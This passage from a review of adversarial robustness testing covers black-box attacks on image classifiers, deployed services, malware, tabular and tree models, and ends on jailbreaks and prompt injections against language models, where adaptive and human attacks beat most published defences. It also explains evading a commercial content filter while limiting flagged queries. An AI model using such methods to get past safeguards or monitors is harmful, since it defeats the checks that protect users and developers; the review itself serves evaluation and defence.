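Zheng and colleagues also provide some indirect evidence by comparing how many queries different attacks needed for each of 1,000 ImageNet images on an ordinary ResNet-50. Some images were hard for every attack, and plots of the surrounding decision boundaries suggested that these images were far from any boundary. If distance from the boundary is the main reason an image resists attack, most attacks should break the same images first, and black-box attacks would mainly break a subset of what AutoAttack breaks. This is a reasonable expectation for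 models with good gradients, but nobody can confirm it for Swin-L without results for individual images.

### Changes of ranking

A model's rank under AutoAttack doesn't always predict its rank under other attacks. The clearest example in RobustBlack was an ensemble that combines an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one to improve accuracy on unchanged images. It ranked second on the leaderboard, and AutoAttack succeeded against it on only 25.48% of images, the lowest rate of the nine models. Yet it was the most vulnerable of the nine to BASES and to six of the transfer attacks. BASES succeeded against it on 4.77% of images, compared with 2.36% for the ResNet-18, even though AutoAttack succeeded twice as often against the ResNet-18 as against the ensemble.

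Djilani and colleagues think the ensemble did worse against ordinary surrogates because it contains an ordinary network that resembles them. The later experiment, which used robust surrogates, supports this explanation. The ensemble did slightly better than Swin-L against BASES and against seven of the nine transfer attacks, so the ranking of the two models depended on which surrogates the attacker had.

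Similarly, among the three ResNets with standard adversarial training, the ResNet-18 was the weakest under AutoAttack and Square Attack but the strongest against all ten transfer attacks. Most of those attacks used a WideResNet-50-2 as the surrogate, which is much closer in design to the two larger ResNets than to the ResNet-18. But all these transfer rates were below 3%, and some differed by only a few tenths of a percentage point, so the order reflects the choice of surrogate more than any real danger.

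An older benchmark from Tsinghua University shows larger changes because it includes defences that would not qualify for RobustBench. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*, Dong, Fu and colleagues tested 15 attacks on eight CIFAR-10 models and eight ImageNet models. The next table gives the accuracy of five of the CIFAR-10 models at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The last three columns are score-based attacks with up to 20,000 queries. BIM is essentially PGD without a random start, NES uses the gradient estimate of Ilyas and colleagues, and NAttack learns a distribution of random changes likely to fool the model.

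| Model | BIM, white-box | BIM, transfer | NES | SPSA | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.0% | 70.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 48.3% | 70.2% | 65.5% | 61.1% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 56.8% | 72.2% | 66.7% | 64.9% | 55.8% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | 12.2% | 71.4% | 12.1% | 9.7% | 2.4% |
| Random self-ensemble | 23.5% | 60.0% | 79.7% | 78.7% | 48.6% |

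The random self-ensemble, which adds noise inside the network and averages the predictions, ranked first under NES and SPSA but well behind both adversarially trained models under white-box BIM. Dong and colleagues conclude that randomised defences resist query attacks. But NAttack, which like NES and SPSA uses only the model's scores, cut the same defence's accuracy to 48.6%, below that of TRADES. The ranking depended on the attack as well as on how much access the attacker had to the model.

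The transfer column is even more misleading, because the undefended network appears as robust as the adversarially trained one, although every score-based attack reduced the undefended network's accuracy to zero. Dong and colleagues used the TRADES model as the surrogate for both, and adversarial examples from a robust surrogate often fail on an ordinary network. A single transfer test can therefore make an undefended model look robust if the surrogate is a poor match.

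NAttack also reduced accuracy more than any of the study's white-box attacks did on TRADES, the ensemble of diverse networks and a defence that uses JPEG compression. The difference on TRADES was only one percentage point. The white-box attacks were simple gradient methods that predate AutoAttack, so the result casts more doubt on older white-box tests than on current ones.

Zheng and colleagues found that the ranking also depends on what the tester measures. Adversarial training lowered attackers' success rates without greatly increasing the number of queries, whereas random input noise mainly raised the number of queries. The altered-scores defence of Chen and colleagues stopped many score-based attacks when attackers made few queries, and Zheng and colleagues call it an "ideal lightweight defense method". However, they tested it only against score-based attacks, and it can't stop the label-only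 attacks in the same benchmark.

Dong and colleagues recommend replacing single scores with two curves, one showing how accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows and the other how it falls as the attack gets more steps or queries. They found that TRADES was more accurate than PGD-based adversarial training under white-box attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05, but less accurate at 0.15. Those budgets are about 13 and 38 brightness steps, both well above the usual limit of 8, so the reversal would not change the order on RobustBench. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) also argues for testing at several budgets, since AutoAttack's variety of attacks doesn't show how a model behaves when the allowed change is larger or smaller.

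## Do laboratory success rates hold for deployed systems?

Almost all the success rates so far come from models that researchers ran on their own computers. They could submit an image as exact numbers, read every confidence score, and make more than 100 free queries a second. A commercial image service usually receives a compressed file, crops and shrinks the picture, and returns rounded scores for a few classes or just a label. The provider may also charge for each query, limit how many a user can make, and suspend suspicious accounts. Standard attacks tend to do worse under these conditions, but an attacker who knows how the service processes images can regain much of the lost success rate, and the processing can introduce new weaknesses.

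### Encoding and resizing

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlstrom (2025), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, challenge research papers that report success rates above 95% with fewer than 1,000 queries. They argue that several common mistakes make these attacks look more dangerous to online services than they are. An earlier version, *Distributed Black-box Attack* (2022), describes three:

- Researchers add the changes to raw pixel values. Services often receive JPEG files, and JPEG compression can remove part of a faint pattern.
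- They add the changes after shrinking the picture. This assumes that the attacker knows the network's input size, and it leaves far fewer pixels to search.
- Some attacks submit impossible images. Bandits, for example, doesn't keep its trial images between 0 and 255 while it estimates gradients, and a real service would reject values outside that range.

Skipping the file format and the resizing is a mistake only in a claim about deployed services. Robust accuracy is measured on the network's own input, so a test of the network alone can reasonably leave out both.

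Wu and colleagues put standard ImageNet networks on a cloud service they had built, then attacked the networks both locally and through the service. They used 1,000 images, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05 and at most 1,000 queries per image. SimBA succeeded on only about 5% of images either way. Square Attack succeeded less often through the service and needed more queries. The success rate of Bandits dropped sharply because the resizing method ignores many of the original pixels, so the gradient at those pixels is zero. These results are good evidence that encoding and resizing hinder standard attacks, but the attacks had not been adapted to the service.

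Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini (2022) adapted the attacks in *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems*. The table gives the average ℓ2 size of the change that HopSkipJump, a label-only attack, needed to fool an ImageNet ResNet-18. A larger number means a weaker attack.

| Processing before the network | Standard attack | Attack adapted to the processing |
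|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – |
| Cropping from 256 to 224 pixels | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels, nearest-neighbour | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrinking from 1,024 to 224 pixels, bilinear | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Nearest-neighbour shrinking keeps only about one pixel in 21, but the standard attack changes all of them, so most of its change never reaches the network. If the attack spreads its change evenly, the total ℓ2 size grows by the square root of 21, or about 4.6. Multiplying 3.6 by 4.6 gives a result close to the 16.5 that Sitawarin and colleagues measured. Extra queries didn't solve the problem, because the standard attacks stopped improving after about 10,000 queries.

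An attacker can work out how a service processes images by guessing and checking each guess against the returned labels. This took about 49 queries when the service used a common resizing setting and 632 when the size could be anything from 200 to 800 pixels. The attacker can then reuse the answer for every later image.

Sitawarin and colleagues' adapted attacks are roughly as effective as attacks on the model alone when a service only crops or only resizes images. They are less effective against a realistic combination of steps, although the paper says they match attacks on the model alone. When the service resized, cropped and compressed each image, an adapted attack aiming for a particular wrong class needed an average change of 153.7, compared with 283.1 for the standard attack and 19.1 for an attack on the model alone.

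Secret processing can hinder transfer attacks too. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) found that transfer attacks succeeded significantly less often when the target and surrogate selected different bytes from each file. But nearly all the attacks succeeded once the attacker made larger changes than the defender had used in training.

### What the attacker can see

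Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers and sorted them by what the attacker has:

- **Queries.** The attacker either can test images on the target first or has to submit the final image without any feedback.
- **Feedback.** The service returns only a label, the scores of the top k classes, or every score.
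- **Data quality.** The attacker's own images and labels overlap with the target's training data completely, partly or not at all.
- **Data quantity.** The attacker either has enough data to train a useful model or does not.

Most research covers only a few of these combinations. Suya and colleagues found no attack designed for an attacker who has plenty of data that only partly resembles the target's, although they consider this perhaps the most realistic case. Most transfer attacks rely on a surrogate trained on the same kind of data as the target. Transfer rates against a service with private training data may therefore be even lower than the low rates Djilani and colleagues measured on robust ImageNet models.

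Many services return scores for only the top k classes, but just one of the 164 attacks, the partial-information attack by Ilyas and colleagues, was designed for this setting. An untargeted attack is easy to adapt because the correct class stays on top, and its score stays visible, until the attack succeeds. A targeted attack is harder to adapt because the service doesn't report the target class's score until that class enters the top k. The attacker therefore has to start from an image of the target class, as in a targeted label-only attack.

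Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack for a service that returns only the top score. With up to 100,000 queries, it succeeded on over 30% of images and clearly beat the attack by Ilyas and colleagues. But SignFlip, which uses only the predicted label, did better at most query counts. Extra information can't make an attacker weaker, so researchers hadn't found a good way to use the score. At 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded on about 20% of images, while the best attack using all the scores succeeded on nearly all of them. Laboratory success rates that depend on full scores are therefore a poor guide to attacks on services that return fewer.

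Published query counts can also be too high, because researchers often compare attacks without giving each one all the available resources. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack four surrogate models and queried the target only for images on which transfer from the surrogates failed. The average number of queries fell from 2,317 to 117, and the attack still succeeded every time. Ilyas and colleagues fooled a commercial classifier in 2018, and *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) used substitute models to attack a commercial image service with about 500 queries. These cases show that attacks on real services were possible, but they don't provide a success rate for today's services.

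### Queries that raise an alarm

Some queries cost the attacker more than others. A social media platform will normally publish a harmless photograph, but if its filter flags an upload as sexual content, the platform may block the picture and eventually suspend the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore calculate the cost of an attack as

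cost = Q_total · c₀ + Q_flagged · c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of queries, Q_flagged is the number that the filter flags, c₀ is the basic cost of a query, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag.

Many queries from standard label-only attacks get flagged. In a test on ImageNet, Debenedetti and colleagues counted a query as flagged if the network still gave the image its original class. RayS needed a median of 328 queries to reduce the change to the image to 8/255, and 244 of them were flagged. HopSkipJump needed a median of 3,591 queries, of which 1,789 were flagged.

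Bisection causes many of these flags. It takes about 14 queries to find the decision boundary to within one part in 10,000, and roughly half of them are flagged. An attack can instead start on the safe side and move towards the original in small steps until the filter flags an image. This takes up to 10,000 queries but causes only one flag. A coarse search of 100 steps followed by a fine search of 100 takes at most 200 queries and causes two flags.

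Debenedetti and colleagues used this idea to modify RayS and tested it on 200 images against a commercial detector of sexual content. The modified attack needed 311 queries, 79 of them flagged, while the original needed 225, 172 of them flagged. By their formula, which adds up queries and flags, the modified attack has the lower total if a flag counts about as much as an ordinary query or more.

The trade-off was much worse for ℓ2 attacks. A modified HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a little over a third but made about 1,400 times as many unflagged ones, so it saves money only if a flagged query costs more than about 3,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate from platforms' published rules that the real ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, so the modified attack may or may not save money. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) criticises earlier work for ignoring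 the cost of unflagged queries, which can number in the millions for every hundred flags. These queries could also trigger a monitor that looks for similar images. Even a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert defenders, according to *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024).

The commercial detector was also much harder to fool than the laboratory models. The median change was 32/255, large enough for people to notice and four times the 8/255 that RayS reached in the laboratory. Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that rounding caused the gap, because RayS looks for slight reductions in the change and an ordinary image file can't record differences smaller than 1/255. The detector was a different model from the laboratory ones, so rounding may explain only part of the gap.

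### Running time and success curves

Wu and colleagues report that each online query takes 0.5 to 2 seconds. At that rate, 1,000 queries in a row take 8 to 33 minutes, compared with about ten seconds on a local graphics processor. The label-only attack by Ilyas and colleagues needs a median of 2.7 million queries, which would take about a month at one query per second. In Wu and colleagues' tests, sending queries for several images at once made attacks about five times faster on average. Slow responses are therefore a serious obstacle to the least efficient attacks but a minor one to an attack that needs a few hundred queries.

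Query counts leave out the attacker's own computing time. Suya and colleagues compared RayS with BayesOpt, a label-only attack that chooses each new query using a statistical model of past answers. BayesOpt succeeded more often with the same small number of queries, but RayS did much better in the same running time. The better choice therefore depends on whether queries or computing time is scarcer. For example, an attacker who has the target model on their own device, but can't read its weights because they are encrypted, may be able to query it without limit.

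Running time matters for transfer attacks as well. Researchers usually compare them after a fixed number of iterations, often 40 for targeted attacks. Suya and colleagues found that the fixed limit greatly understated the threat from one attack, MIDI-FGSM, whose success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% when it ran for longer. After 100 iterations each, MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than another attack, SMI-FGSM, but it ran almost twice as fast and succeeded more often when both had the same time.

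More iterations don't always make a transfer attack more successful. Against an adversarially trained network, one attack's success rate peaked after about ten iterations, while its loss on the surrogates kept improving. An attacker who can't query the target wouldn't know when to stop, so a researcher who reports the peak success rate assumes knowledge the attacker wouldn't have in practice.

For attacks that use queries, Dong and colleagues recommend plotting the success rate against the number of queries, which is more informative than giving only a final rate. Square Attack reached 100% both with and without surrogates, but one version needed about twenty times as many queries. In another of Suya and colleagues' tests, the first query fooled an undefended network on about 35% of images. The success rate after the first few queries matters most to a spammer who has thousands of pictures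 and needs only some of them to get through. For someone who must get one particular picture past a filter, the rate after many queries may matter more. If a provider blocks accounts after 200 queries, the relevant figure is the success rate within 200 queries.

### Compression, detectors and human viewers

An attack can succeed during the search and still fail when someone uses the finished image. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, tested whether adversarial images survive JPEG compression, escape an automatic detector and look normal to people. They used three existing score-based attacks and a new one, ECLIPSE, to try to make a ResNet-152 classify pictures of cats as dogs. ECLIPSE uses a surrogate model to help estimate the gradient at a sample of pixels, then blurs the estimate to smooth the change. SimBA-DCT, a version of SimBA, adds wave patterns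 instead of changing single pixels.

The detector was a simple classifier of coarse and fine patterns, similar to the one Lorenz and colleagues used. Its AUC is the chance that it gives a random adversarial image a higher suspicion score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the last column, 127 people rated how altered the images looked.

| Attack | Survived compression | Detector's AUC | Ratings of "not altered" or "slightly visible" |
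|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.50 | 62.55% |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 0.63 | 27.23% |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 0.73 | 82.34% |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 0.96 | 8.94% |

Square Attack needed relatively few queries, but its images were the easiest for both the detector and the viewers to spot. ECLIPSE evaded the detector but needed a median of 8,125 queries, a number that might itself attract attention.

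The paper's conclusion reports an 89% success rate for ECLIPSE after compression, compared with 27% for Square Attack. Those figures are the percentages of images for which the classifier's confidence in the "dog" label fell by less than 0.3. ECLIPSE stops as soon as that confidence passes 0.5, so an image that loses almost 0.3 may no longer be classified as a dog. Under the stricter limit used in the table, a loss of less than 0.05, 28 of ECLIPSE's 150 images survived and 23 of Square Attack's, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

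The experiment probably overstates how much these obstacles would hinder a determined attacker. Panebianco and colleagues trained the detector on images from the same attacks, and none of the attacks tried to avoid it. They also compressed the images only after the search had finished. If a service compresses every query, the scores already reflect the compression, so the search will tend to keep changes that survive it. The ℓ∞ budgets were also large, at 0.1 for the compression and detection tests and 0.05 for the survey, compared with the usual 0.03 on CIFAR-10. Smaller changes would be harder to see, though they might also fool the network less often.

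Visible noise doesn't always matter to the attacker. In the test on the commercial detector of sexual content, the altered pictures looked noisy but still showed what the detector was supposed to block. A human viewer can prevent harm only if they see the picture in time and recognise that something is wrong.

### Weaknesses outside the network

Testing the network alone can also miss attacks that work on the whole service. The adapted attack by Sitawarin and colleagues needed a smaller change with JPEG compression than without it (1.5 instead of 3.6). Rounding is a plausible reason, because a tiny change can push a value over a rounding threshold and reach the network as a larger change.

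Resizing creates a more serious problem. If a service keeps only one pixel in 21, an attacker who knows which ones can change only those. The full-size picture then looks almost normal, but the network receives a different picture. The network may classify that picture correctly, so adversarial training wouldn't help. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that these attacks need no access to the model. It also reports that detectors caught 99% to 100% of them when the attacker replaced the entire resized picture.

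Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, combined this weakness with an ordinary label-only search to exploit the resizing step and the network together. They report that most existing defences against scaling attacks failed against the combination, and they also demonstrated the problem on a commercial service. A benchmark that attacks only the network would give the same score to a service that resizes images safely and to one that doesn't.

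## Does the problem extend beyond image classifiers?

Researchers also run adversarial tests on malware detectors, network monitors, phishing filters and language models. Gradients are often less useful for these systems than for image classifiers because they describe the effect of very small changes, and many changes to a program, a network record or a sentence can't be small.

### Small steps and valid inputs

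Raising one pixel value by 1/255 produces another valid image, unless the value is already at its maximum, and no other pixel has to change. If the gradient indicates that the change would help an attack, the attacker can make it directly.

A record of network traffic can't be altered as freely. Suppose it lists the protocol as a number (6 for TCP, 17 for UDP), the number of packets, the number of bytes and the average packet size. Following the gradient might mean adding 0.1 to the protocol number and 0.3 to the packet count, but no real traffic uses protocol 6.1 or contains 10.3 packets. The attacker could send one extra packet instead, but that would also raise the byte count and probably change the average size, which might undo the benefit. Switching from TCP to UDP changes the protocol number by 11, and the gradient at 6 may not predict the classifier's output at 17.

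Adversarial programs are even harder to construct. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers a classifier takes as input, from the problem space of real objects. A gradient attack on a malware detector produces a new list of numbers, but the attacker needs a working program with those features. There is usually no formula for finding one, so the search "cannot be purely gradient-based". The attacker has to edit the program, and an edit meant to change one feature often changes others. The edited program must also do the same job as before, survive processing such as the removal of unused code, and look plausible to an analyst.

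Attacks can succeed despite these rules. Pierazzi and colleagues transplanted code into malicious Android apps and evaded both a leading detector and a hardened version of it, taking a few minutes per app on average. The evidence for network traffic is weaker. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) points out that existing attacks on real packets lack a check that the altered traffic is still malicious in practice.

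A test in feature space can be a poor guide to attacks on real programs. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) attacked a Windows malware detector in two ways. White-box PGD changed the detector's input numbers directly, while MalGuise, a score-based attack, edited the program and kept it working. PGD succeeded every time and MalGuise 13% of the time. Training against PGD cut its success rate to as little as 3.2% but gave no protection against MalGuise. Training against MalGuise cut that attack's success rate to 5.1% but left the detector fully vulnerable to PGD. These results are consistent because the two tests allowed different changes, as with few-pixel attacks on images.

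### Gradients and search under the same rules

*Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared a gradient attack and a search attack that had to obey the same rules. Their gradient attack, CAPGD, adapts APGD to records by penalising broken rules and repairing some fields after each step. The search attack, MOEVA, uses an evolutionary algorithm and needs only the model's scores. They counted invalid records as failed attacks. The table gives robust accuracy for some of the 20 combinations of dataset and neural network.

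| Data | Network | Unchanged records | CAPGD (gradient) | MOEVA (search) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Botnet traffic | TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% |
| Botnet traffic | VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% |
| Botnet traffic | RLN | 97.8% | 97.8% | 94.0% |
| Phishing URLs | STG | 93.3% | 72.6% | 58.2% |
| Credit applications | VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% |
| Intensive-care patients | TabTransformer | 75.5% | 48.0% | 59.2% |

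The botnet data had 360 rules, and CAPGD didn't lower accuracy on any of the five networks, even with more steps. When MOEVA ran for ten times as many iterations, accuracy fell to zero on both VIME and RLN, so RLN's earlier 94.0% accuracy was mostly the result of stopping the search too early.

On the intensive-care data, which had about 30 rules, CAPGD was stronger than MOEVA on all five networks. The design of the gradient attack also mattered. On phishing URLs, TabTransformer kept 91.9% accuracy under an older gradient attack that also accounted for the rules, but only 10.9% under CAPGD.

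Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, used the same attacks on TabICL, a model that classifies a record by reading it alongside labelled examples. On phishing URLs, its accuracy fell from 96.7% to 82.9% under CAPGD, and to 20.2% when MOEVA attacked the records that CAPGD had failed to break. Adversarial records built on RLN, a different kind of network, and transferred to TabICL lowered its accuracy further, to 17.5%. CAPGD had found nearly all of those records, so RLN's gradients led to inputs that fooled TabICL far more often than TabICL's own gradients did. This is strong evidence that TabICL's gradients were masked on these data. On the credit and intensive-care data, adding MOEVA lowered TabICL's accuracy by only about eight points.

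### Decision trees

Many security products use ensembles of decision trees. A tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so its output can change only when a feature crosses a threshold. Its derivative is zero almost everywhere, as it is for rounding.

Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested two tree ensembles, a random forest and XGBoost, on one dataset of phishing URLs and three of network traffic. They used three black-box attacks: ZOO, which estimates the gradient from scores; Square Attack; and HopSkipJump. They summarised each result as a robustness index, the average accuracy as the ℓ∞ budget rises from 0 to 0.3:

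RI = (1/0.3) · ∫₀^0.3 accuracy(ε) dε.

Budgets are in standard deviations, so the largest lets an attack move every feature by up to 0.3 of that feature's standard deviation. The table gives the index for XGBoost.

| Data | Accuracy without attack | ZOO | HopSkipJump | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing URLs | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.653 | 0.362 |
| UNSW-NB15 (traffic) | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.806 | 0.299 |
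| NF-ToN-IoT (traffic) | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.516 | 0.460 |
| HIKARI-2021 (encrypted traffic) | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.894 | 0.438 |

A tester who used only ZOO would have concluded that XGBoost was almost perfectly robust on three of the four datasets. ZOO makes a tiny change to each feature and compares the model's scores, which are usually identical because no feature has crossed a threshold in the decision trees. More queries would not have fixed this. On the phishing data, ZOO already had 980 queries per record at each budget, to Square Attack's 150, and giving it ten times as many steps made no difference. Over five repetitions, the gap between the two attacks averaged 0.53 to 0.58 on every dataset.

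ZOO did better against the random forest, which averages many trees, so its output is smoother. But ZOO's results could still mislead. On UNSW-NB15, the forest's index was 0.806 under ZOO and 0.184 under Square Attack. HopSkipJump gave 0.844, but it had only eight rounds of 20 random moves, whereas the original attack starts with 100 moves in a single round, so its results probably make both ensembles look too robust.

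All three attacks are black-box, so these results compare gradient estimation with other kinds of search, not white-box access with black-box access. Rajhans and Khawarey also tested a small neural network on two of the datasets, but only with the white-box attacks FGSM and PGD, which they considered strictly stronger than black-box ones. PGD did worse than the single-step FGSM because its steps were too small. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, a third of the largest budget. With steps of 0.1, PGD lowered the index on UNSW-NB15 from 0.761 to 0.674, below FGSM's 0.713. A white-box attack with a poor setting had again overstated robustness, and nobody ran a black-box attack on this network as a check.

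The low scores under Square Attack also have a weakness, because none of the attacks had to produce valid records. According to the paper, the phishing features take only two or three values each. The two values of a yes-or-no feature are at least two standard deviations apart, so any change within the budget of 0.3 gives a value that no real URL could have. The index of 0.362 is therefore good evidence that ZOO missed adversarial inputs within the stated budget, but a phisher limited to real web addresses might do much worse.

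Other recent work on intrusion detection, which looks for attacks in network traffic, also relies on gradient attacks. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) assumes that models which withstand white-box attacks "will necessarily resist weaker black-box variants". elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested about 2,200 configurations with FGSM, PGD and BIM. They conclude that shallow networks with few input features and a common activation function, ReLU, are inherently robust. They may be right, but a gradient-free attack would be a useful check, because the undefended ballot classifiers also looked robust to PGD until researchers changed its loss function.

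### A malware defence and its black-box tests

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025) did run such a check in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense*. Their defence passes a file's features through a neural network ten times, randomly switching off some of its units each time, and measures how much the answers vary. If they vary a lot, the defence rounds the features more coarsely and gives more weight to a second classifier. The adaptive attack averages over the randomness and uses an approximate gradient for the rounding. The table gives attack success rates.

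| Attack | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 68.4% | 31.2% |
| PGD | 71.6% | 35.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 72.6% | 37.2% |
| APGD | 69.3% | 31.2% |
| Adaptive gradient attack | – | 31.5% |
| Square Attack | – | 24.3% |
| HopSkipJump | – | 18.7% |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi argue that the consistent results across gradient and black-box attacks indicate "genuine robustness rather than gradient masking". Their white-box attacks were stronger than their black-box attacks, which is expected when gradients work. But the same pattern appears when gradients are masked and the black-box attacks are also weak, as with PGD and SignHunter on the MNIST network.

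The attacks in this case may well have been weak. The paper gives no black-box results for the undefended network, so it doesn't show that Square Attack or HopSkipJump works well on these data even without the defence. Each file has 2,381 features, so HopSkipJump's limit of 3,000 queries may have been too low. The defence's randomness would also disrupt both attacks.

The adaptive attack is an even bigger concern because it succeeded less often than ordinary PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack, neither of which the paper describes as adapted to the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attacks, so a good adaptive attack should succeed at least as often. The paper doesn't give a perturbation budget for every attack, so the budgets may have differed. If they did, the success rates aren't comparable and their consistency means little.

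Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also checked that the variance of the gradient stayed below a limit, but a gradient that was zero everywhere would pass that check. They credit "gradient disruption" from the rounding for the defence's performance against the Carlini and Wagner attack, which is close to a description of gradient masking. The defence may well add some robustness, but these tests can't rule out that masking accounts for much of the apparent gain.

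### Language models

Most adversarial research on language models concerns jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content its developer has tried to prevent, and prompt injections, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page.

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The model converts each token into numbers, so an attacker with white-box access can compute a gradient for those numbers. But a small step along the gradient almost never produces the numbers for another token. The attacker has to choose a nearby token instead, and its effect may be very different from the gradient-based estimate.

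In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe the resulting searches as extremely inefficient and close to random. They add that human experts often devise the best attacks on language models, whereas automated attacks outperformed people on image classifiers.

A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a language model is robust. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes a way to test the attack. Researchers first use brute force to find a text that makes the model produce a particular rare output, then run the attack on the same set of possible texts. If the attack finds neither that text nor another that works, the attack is at fault. Brute force is practical only when the set of possible texts is small enough to search. The exact solvers for small image networks provide a similar check.

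*The Attacker Moves Second* re-examined 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The four ways of testing compared as follows:

- **Fixed tests** reuse attacks that worked on earlier models. They gave the most misleading results. One defence had a 2% attack success rate on a fixed test and 96% under an adaptive search.
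- **Gradient methods** reached 96% against one jailbreak defence, but the paper calls them unreliable in general and recommends methods that work directly on text.
- **Automated search** tries many texts and keeps those that bring the attack closer to success. It succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of four filters that try to detect malicious text, and 71% of the time against the fourth. A related method, which trains a second language model to propose attacks, was also effective.
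- **Human testers** succeeded in every scenario they attempted. On a subset that both groups attacked, people succeeded in 100% of cases and the automated search in 69%.

The human result combines the efforts of more than 500 people in a competition, so it doesn't show that a typical person beats the search. The defences were also tested on different benchmarks, and the researchers chose the defences to cover a range of techniques, so the results can't be used to rank them or estimate how often a new one would fail. But the results show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed test is very poor evidence of robustness. They also suggest that gradient-free attacks, which mostly serve as a check on white-box attacks for image classifiers, are currently the main test for language models.

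### Where the comparison with images breaks down

Robust accuracy on images depends on an agreed set of allowed changes that keep the correct answer the same. Jailbreaks have no such limit. The developer wants the model to withhold harmful content whatever the user writes, so an attack can be a text of any length or a conversation of many turns. Researchers could define a narrower problem, such as adding a fixed number of tokens to a given request, but Rando and colleagues note that the field has largely avoided this to study realistic attackers.

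Success is also harder to measure. An image attack succeeds if the predicted label is wrong, which a program can check. For a jailbreak, a person or another language model has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Many automated judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even if it is useless to the attacker. Adversarial text can also fool the judge. A defence that filters answers in much the same way as the judge may get a near-perfect score while letting through the harmful answers that both miss.

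Attacks on images give a firm upper bound on robust accuracy. A success rate that depends on a judge may be too high or too low, so it gives no such bound unless someone checks the answers. *The Attacker Moves Second* checked its successful attacks by hand for this reason. Prompt injections can be easier to score, because a test environment can record whether the model sent an email or deleted a file.

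Tests can also be difficult to repeat, because companies often update their models without announcing it. Some researchers argue that the field is making progress anyway, since newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement in the worst case, which is what robust accuracy measures for image classifiers.

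## How should robustness be tested and reported?

Many of the mistakes in earlier sections leave visible signs, and the 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues turns the most common ones into a checklist. Each item was included because it would have exposed a flaw in several published evaluations. They still call the list "neither necessary nor sufficient". A worthless defence could probably satisfy every item, while the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defences of the time, fails to satisfy them all.

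Testers should first state a threat model in which the attacker knows how the defence works. The defender may keep something secret only if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out from queries. This allows random numbers drawn afresh for each image, but not a fixed random vector added to the network's output, because an attacker can recover that vector by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

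Robustness tests should use attacks that work in different ways. BIM and PGD are nearly identical, so running both adds little. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least one attack that doesn't use gradients, one that uses only the model's output labels, and one transferred from a model as similar to the target as possible. They also warn against relying on the attack used in training, since the model may have learned to stop that attack specifically.

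Several checks on the results are cheap:

- **Steps.** An attack with many steps should succeed at least as often as one with a single step. PGD failed this check on the network-traffic data of Rajhans and Khawarey because its steps were too small.
- **Budget.** Success should grow with the perturbation budget. On the ballot classifier with the cross-entropy loss, it fell instead.
- **No limit.** With an unlimited budget the attack should succeed every time, if only by turning the picture into one of another class.
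- **Convergence.** Doubling the number of steps should change almost nothing. At 8/255, white-box attacks generally converge in fewer than 100 or 1,000 steps, while black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries.
- **Access.** White-box attacks should beat both black-box attacks and random noise, on nearly every image as well as on average.

These checks detect attacks that fail badly. But an attack could pass them all and still miss a third of the adversarial examples at the usual budget, if it improves steadily as the budget grows.

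### Planting adversarial examples

A more demanding check is to run the attack on a model that certainly has adversarial examples. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, build such a model by replacing the last layer of the defended network. Their binarisation test has five steps for each image:

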